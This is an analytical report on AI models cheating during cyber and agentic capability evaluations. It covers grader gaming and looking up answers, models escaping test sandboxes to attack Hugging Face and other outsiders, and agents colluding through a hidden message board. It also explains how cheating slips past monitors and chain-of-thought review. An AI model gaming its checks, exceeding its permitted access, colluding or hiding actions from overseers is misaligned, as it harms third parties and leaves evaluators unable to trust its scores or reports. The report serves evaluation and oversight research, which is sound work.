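CAISI's definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a score, and AISI's for judging how a model behaves, since a model that ignores limits in a test may also ignore them in real use. AISI's use of the label does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

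Both definitions leave some cases unsettled. An unforeseen shortcut, like those the o1 models found in 2024, can be cheating if the evaluation tests a particular technique, but a fair pass if it tests whether the model can break in at all. Evaluators therefore need to decide beforehand what each task is meant to test.

### Finding the answer and gaming the grader

CAISI divides cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scorer to earn a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

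Contamination often comes from the internet. For example, Cybench's challenges come from past competitions, and many competitors have published their solutions. Answers can also leak from the test environment. CAISI discovered that its agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it.

CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination, as when GPT-6 Astra recalled a published flaw during an ExploitBench task. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented that.

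Looking something up during a test isn't always contamination. CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the real-world setting the test imitates. GPT-5.6 Sol got its first lead on a FrontierCyber challenge from a newly published fix, which a real attacker could also have read, so that pass is probably fair by this standard.

In 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cases where models had passed by cheating. The table gives the results, which CAISI describes as lower bounds. SWE-bench Verified is a programming test in which models repair real software.

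| Benchmark | What the models did | Class | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at later versions of the software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the automatic tests without properly fixing the fault | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

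The Cybench figure is an average over many models, but CAISI found three such passes from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from the other models. GPT-5's score was therefore inflated by more than the average suggests. When a developer compares a new model with an older one, the new model may score higher only because it is better at finding published answers.

The CVE-Bench figure is more worrying than it looks because it is a share of all runs, not just of passes. If a model passes 20 of 100 runs and five of those passes came from cheating, the reported rate is 5%, but a quarter of the passes are false.

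The high rate on CVE-Bench is partly due to its tasks. CAISI's search covered only 15 of them, and several models had found loopholes in the same few. One of those models was GPT-4o, which was fairly weak by then, so this kind of cheating did not require great skill. The benchmark's developers also found problems in the public version. ddkang reports in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they made two major fixes and that the agents' success rates fell. Scores from before and after those fixes aren't comparable.

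Contamination can have a much larger effect than it did on Cybench. CAISI cites work by Scale AI, another evaluator, which found models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked one website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. In one of its Cybench comparisons, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their task attempts. None of the guesses was right, so they did not change any score, but they show that a low rate of successful cheating may be due more to the test's design than to models not trying to cheat.

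### The o1-preview case

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's tests of o1-preview in September 2024. The model was supposed to find and exploit a flaw in software on another machine, but a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure stopped that machine from starting, so the task could not be solved as intended.

The model could not connect to its target, so it looked for the cause and found part of the test infrastructure that a misconfiguration had left open. According to OpenAI, it briefly tried to repair the broken challenge. When that failed, it used this access to start the challenge in a different way and obtained the flag.

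OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and similar to the troubleshooting it expects models to do. The infrastructure remained secure because OpenAI had not relied on the misconfigured part for protection. But the company also thought the case showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and access, because they help with so many goals. Here the model met an obstacle, gained more control over its surroundings and used it to finish the task.

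Both parts of OpenAI's assessment are reasonable. An engineer who restarted a broken server would deserve thanks, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model's actions served any purpose beyond getting the flag. But the model also went outside the system it was supposed to attack, and nobody had told it to. Similar behaviour could do real damage where protection is weaker.

OpenAI linked this kind of behaviour to the models' better reasoning. It saw more "reward hacking", its term for finding an easier way to reach a goal when a task is vague or impossible. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not observed such behaviour in its cyber tests of o1, the next model in the series. This is mildly reassuring, but the difference could come from the tests as much as from the model, because a model has less need to look for a way around a task that works.

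Later evidence also links cheating to impossible tasks. CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. AISI reports a more serious case, in which it misconfigured a cyber task and accidentally made it unsolvable. The model persisted and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

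A broken task can therefore distort a model's score and lead the model to take actions the testers never planned for. Checking that every task is solvable is a low-effort precaution against both.

### How often models try to cheat

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed published count of attempted cheating in cyber tests. It ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. All five tried to cheat, though AISI did not prompt them to. The rates below come from AISI's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

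| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 represents 67 runs. With samples of this size, chance could move its rate by about three percentage points either way, even if every run were independent. The results for the three OpenAI models are too close to rank them, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference on these tasks.

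The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models tried more than one approach in a single run. The OpenAI models mostly searched online or attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often tried to get around the test environment's restrictions.

AISI counted these cases with a monitor, a language model that reads the full record of a run, including the reasoning and every action, and labels both the whole run and the individual steps. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified.

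AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If the monitor caught 80% of the runs with cheating, the roughly 60 cases it found for Sol would imply a total of about 75, or nearly 16% of runs. False alarms would inflate the counts, so they are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare.

Readers can't subtract these rates from the models' scores, because the rates include many failed attempts to cheat and AISI's staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results to remove false passes. As far as AISI knows, no passes gained by cheating remain in those results. The rates also can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3% and 4.8%, which count only successful cheating.

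### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that includes much newer models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers do not train on them.

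*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. It had completed the literal task, but no sensible user would have accepted the result. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected as cheating.

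GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences among the lowest rates mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

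Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate on Gray Swan's tasks is good news about its behaviour in ordinary work but only weak evidence about its behaviour in cyber tests, so its passes in those tests still need careful checking. Breaking into another system is plainly wrong in Gray Swan's tasks, whereas in a cyber test the model is told to break into something and has to keep track of which systems it may attack. Testers also often remove some of the safety training beforehand, which could change the model's behaviour.

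It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more. In the experiment with impossible benchmarks, more capable models generally cheated at higher rates. AISI found no clear trend, and in Gray Swan's results some of the most capable models have the lowest rates. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and models. The explanation that best fits all of them is AISI's, that how a developer trains a model has a large effect in addition to the model's capability. The rates for Google's models on Gray Swan's test, which range from 8.0% to 62.8%, support this explanation.

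### Asking the model, and reading its reasoning

AISI tried the easiest check for cheating, which is to ask the model afterwards, and found the answers unreliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but considered it allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding, which is plausible when the task is to hack something and the rules are open to interpretation.

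Testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but this is not reliable on its own either. The Decoder reports that in 87% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.7 cheated, it had written no reasoning for that action, because the model controls when it reasons at length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, the reasoning addressed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step anyway.

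A confession or an explicit plan is still useful because it shows a reviewer where to look, but the absence of one is not evidence of a clean pass. A tester who relied only on Sol's written reasoning would have missed about four in ten of the known cases, so reviewers need to look at what the model did.

The record of actions has been a better source so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn partly from capability evaluations, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and was deceptive. No agent in the incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is encouraging, but the collection can only include incidents that people discovered, so any case in which an agent hid all the evidence would probably be missing.

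### Reviewing transcripts

The most direct check is to have a person read the transcript, the full record of a run, and decide whether the model did what the task required. CAISI had people confirm each successful case of cheating counted in its published rates. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations.

Reading every run takes a lot of time, especially now that a single run can last for hours. Reading a random sample is faster but can easily miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs contain a false pass, as in CAISI's Cybench logs, a reviewer who reads 50 runs at random has a 14% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.997⁵⁰). At the 4.8% rate from CVE-Bench, the chance is about 91%. Reading only the passes helps, since a failed run can't inflate the score.

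Automated review can cover every run and leave the difficult cases to people. Suppose models cheated in 10 of 1,000 passes. An automated reviewer catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or about 50. Most of the flags are false alarms, and one false pass still gets through, but people have only about 59 transcripts to read instead of 1,000.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the organisation built its own reviewer:

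1. It started with deliberately overzealous versions that flagged too much, because a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed case.
2. People read the flagged runs, and CAISI used their decisions to refine the instructions.
3. Several models reviewed each run independently. Where they disagreed, CAISI looked for unclear rules.
4. CAISI told the reviewers whether the run had passed and how the task was meant to be solved, and gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

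Automated reviewers especially needed the intended solution for capture-the-flag challenges, which hide flags in so many ways that the reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating. They became significantly more reliable when CAISI gave them the official solutions. Publishing solutions helps reviewers, but the solutions may also end up in a model's training data, so CAISI suggests that benchmark designers share them only on request.

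Research on programming tasks also supports automated review. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents easy opportunities to cheat and compared three ways of detecting it against human judgement. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding tests that the agents had not seen improved detection only minimally. Cyber tasks are probably harder to judge, because the task is often to gain unauthorised access, so a reviewer has to work out whether the model attacked the right system in a permitted way.

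AISI warns that pressure to keep up with releases may leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks that a confident result requires. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also warns that its current mix of human and automated review may become less effective as models improve, because stronger models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

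### Clearer rules and better-built tasks

Some cheating happens because the testers never stated the rule. CAISI reviewed its own instructions and found that it had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench flags online, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. Another rule was too broad. It barred models from looking up any further information about a flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do.

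CAISI rewrote the rules for CVE-Bench, so models may now inspect the source code but may not look for published attacks or detailed analyses of the flaw. If a model produces the required effect without using the flaw, the attempt counts as a failure. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms from the automated reviewers.

Unless testers enforce the rules, a model that ignores them will outscore an equally able model that follows them. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when violations are rare, and building the check into the scoring when they are common, so that any run that breaks the rules automatically fails.

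Testers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. They can delete files that reveal the answer, stop the model from changing anything the scorer relies on, add checks the model does not know about, and fix faults in the target that allow unintended solutions.

Blocking internet access prevents models from looking up solutions, but CAISI found that they mostly used it to install software and also consulted ordinary documentation. Real attackers can do both, so a test without these resources may underestimate the model. CAISI chose to run its programming tests entirely offline, but to allow software installation and a short list of approved sites in its cyber tests. This compromise is sensible, but it depends on the restrictions working. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face while looking for benchmark answers.

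Testers may configure the same benchmark differently, and readers often can't tell. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly recommend either, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted. It therefore asks benchmark designers to specify what models may use, and asks evaluators to publish transcripts where they can, or at least to describe how they configured the test and reviewed the results.

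### When agents work together

Checking is more complicated when several agents share their work. In OpenAI's expert-led test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model could run up to 64 copies of itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among agents, using 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models.

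Cheating spread easily among the agents. When they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with no shared record to copy from, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

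The experiments were not cyber evaluations, so the percentages may not apply to a team of agents attacking a simulated network. But testers who catch one agent cheating in such a team have good reason to examine everything the other agents did after they could see its work, because several may have copied the cheat, and discarding only the first agent's result would leave theirs in the score.

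## How far does a score move when tasks are broken or passes are disputed?

After reviewing transcripts, testers still have to turn their findings into a score. Impossible tasks lower the score, and undeserved passes raise it. The error can be a few percentage points, but in the best-known case the estimate of one model's ability differed 24-fold depending on how the testers counted its cheating.

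### Tasks that no model has solved

In its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI examined ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had been attempting at the time. Over many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Models had answered the other 700, or 78%, correctly at least once. The 78% combines every model and every attempt, so it is not any single model's score.

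Suppose a model passes 450 of the 898 tasks, a score of 50%. If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, only 700 can be solved, and the model solved 64% of those. A weaker model that passes 360 tasks scores 40% on the full set and 51% on the 700. Including the impossible tasks narrows the gap between the two models from 13 points to 10, but it doesn't change their order. It also lowers the highest possible score to 78%, so a model that had solved every solvable task would still seem to have room for improvement.

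The 64% is right only if every unsolved task is impossible. Nobody has shown that, and the benchmark's short history is a good reason to doubt it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in May. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved 157 tasks, and all the models together had solved 239, leaving 659 unsolved. By OpenAI's later count, models have since found answers to at least 461 of those 659. Excluding every unsolved task in May would have raised Claude Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 66%, even though most of the excluded tasks were solvable.

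Models fail at solvable tasks for many reasons. Wang and colleagues gave each model one two-hour attempt at each task. When they allowed Mythos Preview six hours, it kept solving more tasks and had not clearly levelled off by the end. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw unusable, and it solved only 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. A model's judgement that a task is impossible is therefore poor evidence that it is.

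A working solution proves that a task is possible, but there is no equally simple way to prove that a task is impossible. Some of ExploitGym's Linux tasks come from a collection of flaws that people had already exploited. Many others come from crash reports, and a flaw that crashes a program may not allow anything worse. Wang and colleagues could not supply a solution for every task because these attacks are so hard to write. They note that this has one advantage, because models can't have memorised unpublished solutions.

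*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post by a writer who had analysed the benchmark for Epoch AI, reports that the designers think 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual software defences switched off. The share is probably lower with the defences on. OpenAI's models have answered 78% of the tasks, which is above even the top of the designers' range. The designers may have been too pessimistic, or some of the correct answers may have relied on a different flaw from the one in the task. If the designers' estimate is right, the model that passed 450 tasks solved between 72% and 84% of the solvable ones.

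The same 450 passes could therefore mean a score of 50%, 64% or as much as 84%. This mostly doesn't matter when comparing two models on the same tasks, but it matters a great deal to a developer trying to rule out a capability, because a model that seems to fail half the time may be failing only at tasks that nobody could do.

Unsolved tasks also encourage cheating, which can raise a score. In the July incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on an improvised message board were among the 198 unsolved ones, which make up only 22% of the benchmark.

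### Scorers that accept too much

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits validity into two requirements. Task validity means a model can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means the scorer's result matches what the model achieved. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and eight came with no acknowledgement of their design weaknesses.

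Some of these faults lowered scores. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. Thirteen out of 46 is also 28%, so they seem to have assumed that the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task, and the true loss was probably somewhat smaller.

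An impossible task can also raise a score if doing nothing counts as a pass. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the scorer passes any run that leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o.

The cyber example in the study is CVE-Bench, where Zhu and colleagues found two faulty checks. One accepted signs of an attempted attack without confirming that the attack had worked, which inflated performance by 32.5%. The other gave credit for reaching a server that agents could reach without attacking the target. Success rates fell by 10% after the repair. Overall, Zhu and colleagues report that their corrections removed 33 percentage points of overestimation.

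Readers can't correct a published CVE-Bench score by subtracting 33 points. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on cyber agents that improve themselves, lists the benchmark's original results as 7% to 12.5%. A score of 12.5% can't be inflated by 33 points, so the correction must come from other runs. Its size depends on how often an agent does what the faulty check rewards, so repairing the check won't lower the score of an agent that never does it.

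The 90% score on CVE-Bench that helped lead OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High may therefore be unreliable. *CyberEvolver* reports that OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark, although Zhu and colleagues had described the faults seven months earlier and version 2.0 fixes them. OpenAI may have corrected the checks itself, so the score could be accurate, but it could also be far too high. An inflated score would not undermine a precautionary decision, but it would be a poor baseline for later models.

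Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In a test of 100 tasks, 70 might work properly, 20 might be impossible and 10 might pass whatever the model does. A model that can do half of the working tasks would score 45% (35 + 10), close to the 50% it would get if every task worked. A model that can do 90% of them would score 73% (63 + 10), which is 17 points too low, and a model that can do none would score 10%. The first model's score looks reasonable, so a tester who checked only that model would have no reason to suspect the test.

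### Passes by an unintended route

A flag in ExploitGym counts as a success only if the model reached it through the specified flaw. Wang and colleagues published both the number of flags reached and the number of successes.

| Model | Flags retrieved | Successes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
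| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

The choice of counting rule affects the models' results much more than doubts about individual runs do. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks under the strict count, but by 16 if every flag counts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same number of successes, but Opus 4.6 retrieved twice as many flags. The bottom two models change places depending on the rule. Where two AI judges scored the same runs, they agreed on 294 of 313, and people settled the other 19.

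Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it abandoned the specified flaw as a dead end and searched for an entirely new way in.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest published effect comes from METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it was not purely a cyber test, but the same problem can arise in any test where a model cheats.

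METR measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person.
2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. Software and staff flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores.
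4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In these tests, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon under three counting rules. The last column of the table applies each rule to 100 invented runs, of which 40 are proper passes, 20 are passes by cheating and 40 are failures.

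| Runs with cheating count as | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Score on the invented runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 40/100 = 40% |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | 60/100 = 60% |
| Nothing (METR drops them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 40/80 = 50% |

The lowest figure would make Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, and the top of the interval for the third rule, 11,400 hours, equals more than five years.

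In the invented runs, the choice of rule moves the score by at most 20 points. Sol's time horizon moved much further because METR calculates it as the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 5 points each time the task length doubles. If a change of rule raises the success rate by 20 points at every length, it falls to 50% four doublings later, so the time horizon becomes 16 times as long. The horizon moves even further if the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

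The benchmark also has few of the long tasks needed to fit the curve accurately. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those. It warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and both 71 hours and 270 hours are far above that limit.

A time horizon 24 times as long also does not mean 24 times as much ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

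Each confidence interval assumes that its rule is the right one. The interval of 5 to 40 hours leaves out the possibility that METR should have used a different rule, so it makes the 11.3-hour figure look more certain than it is.

### What each rule assumes

For the score to measure how often a model can do the tasks properly, the tester has to guess how the 20 runs with cheating would have turned out without it.

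Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed all 20 without cheating. This is plausible if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. OpenAI found some support for that in the Hugging Face incident, where its agents could become more likely to use forbidden methods as tasks got harder and as they worked longer. But some models may cheat because it is quicker. If Sol took shortcuts on tasks it could have done properly, METR's usual rule underestimates its ability.

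Counting them as successes assumes that the model would have passed all 20, or that the tester doesn't care how it passed. This rule gives the highest possible estimate of the intended skill.

Dropping the 20 missing runs gives a score of 50%, because the model passed 40 of the other 80. This also assumes that it would have passed half of the missing runs, which is fair only if they were otherwise like the rest.

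They may not have been. Suppose half of the 100 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| | Proper passes | Passes by cheating | Failures | Pass rate without the cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy runs | 35 | 5 | 10 | 35/45 = 78% |
| 50 hard runs | 5 | 15 | 30 | 5/35 = 14% |

Dropping the runs in which the model cheated removes 15 hard runs and only 5 easy ones. The remaining set is easier than the original test, so the score of 50% is too high. If the model had passed the dropped runs at the same rate as the other runs of the same difficulty, it would have passed about 4 of the 5 easy ones and 2 of the 15 hard ones, and its overall score would have been 46%. If it had cheated mostly on easy tasks, dropping those runs would have made the score too low.

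When METR dropped Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It therefore had to estimate Sol's performance on long tasks largely from shorter ones, which is why the interval became so wide.

Leaving out runs can distort a result even when nobody cheats. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, so people who tried a task and failed don't affect the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for the failed attempts and found that models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At least for this problem, the trend across models is therefore more reliable than any one model's figure.

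### What a pass by cheating can show

A pass obtained by cheating doesn't measure the intended skill. METR's usual rule reflects this reading, which suits anyone who wants to know how much ordinary work a model can do.

The same pass can be evidence of a different skill, which may matter more in cybersecurity. A model that gets hidden answers out of a protected test has found and exploited a weakness nobody told it about to reach something it was not supposed to have, much as attackers do. Wang and colleagues therefore call the gap between flags and successes an important sign of capability in its own right.

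Cheating is stronger evidence of a model's skill when it is harder to do. In the ferry-company test, a model that finds a copy of the flag left on its own workstation has shown only that it can read files. A model that broke into the well-protected computer hosting the test would have shown more skill than the task required.

Wang and colleagues still use the strict count as their main result, for good reason. It gives every model the same problem and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. But an attacker can use any flaw that works. For a threshold like OpenAI's High level, which concerns what attackers could achieve, Mythos Preview's 226 flags may be more relevant than its 157 successes. The flag count may also overstate the danger, because the targets are old versions of software and a model may already know about other flaws in them that developers have since fixed.

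The unintended passes are also evidence about whether a model follows instructions. *Brief notes* quotes the designers' prompt, which required the attack to make real use of the given flaw. A model that retrieved the flag another way showed hacking skill but didn't follow the prompt, and a single pass rate can't show both.

### What METR concluded

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

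This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is less direct than a successful measurement would have been. A trend shows what to expect of a typical new model and would not reveal an exceptional one. The other benchmark scores help only if cheating didn't distort them too. METR's conclusion also doesn't cover OpenAI's separate cyber thresholds. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, which is much better evidence about the limits of its hacking.

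Disputed passes may become less of a problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. If 2 of 100 runs pass by cheating, the score changes by only 2 points depending on whether they count as successes or failures. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

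METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If future models show much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Testers can choose how to score the cheating they find, but any they miss counts as a success.

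## What happened when evaluations reached real systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI models had acted against real organisations or people during cyber tests. The testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, as is usual in capability tests.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents, all in Irregular's test environment. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests.

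| | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI's range runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the most that two models could do in developing attacks | Measure models' skill at capture-the-flag challenges | Compare a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models |
| Intended boundary | No internet; software packages available only through an internal service | No internet | Attacks on the simulated networks only; open internet for downloading tools |
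| How it failed | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Agents used their permitted internet access against outsiders |
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took credentials and some private data | Three organisations affected, in six of 141,006 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; no known harm |
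| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI found its own link to the attack on 20 July | Anthropic, on 24 July, about three months after the earliest of the three | AISI, on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
| Response | Blocked ExploitGym, locked away the main model, paused some training | Stopped cyber evaluations, then restarted them with new rules | Stopped the runs within an hour of the alert; tightened internet access and monitoring |

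Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten are about 8%. The two figures are not comparable as rates of misbehaviour, because Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, while AISI's models all had access. The rarity of Anthropic's cases helps to explain why nobody saw them earlier. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one.

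### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the package service. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the service this way and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the service, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused the service to break down on 4 July, and responders found signs of a break-in with administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July,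 but agents were on the internet again the next day.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI's security tools had raised useful alarms before the attack, but what one team had seen did not reach the people who decided whether to restart, a problem that stronger isolation would not have fixed.

OpenAI was also slow to connect its agents with the attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It started investigating its agents on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems.

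OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing about this incident, so it may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen yet.

### An attack that could not raise the score

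The agents suspected that Hugging Face held solutions to ExploitGym and went looking for them. Most had already obtained the correct flag for their task by cheating. But some had read about the public version of the benchmark, whose scorer also checks whether the model exploited the intended flaw, and they warned the others that the flag might not be enough. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further attacks on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, independently investigated the agents' behaviour and judged that they were more interested in the scorer than in the answers.

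Some agents left the message board because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others had doubts and then dropped them. One agent paused because its task did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing or misusing the systems around them, and they did this more often as training went on. The benchmark's unsolved tasks and the agents' large reasoning budgets also contributed.

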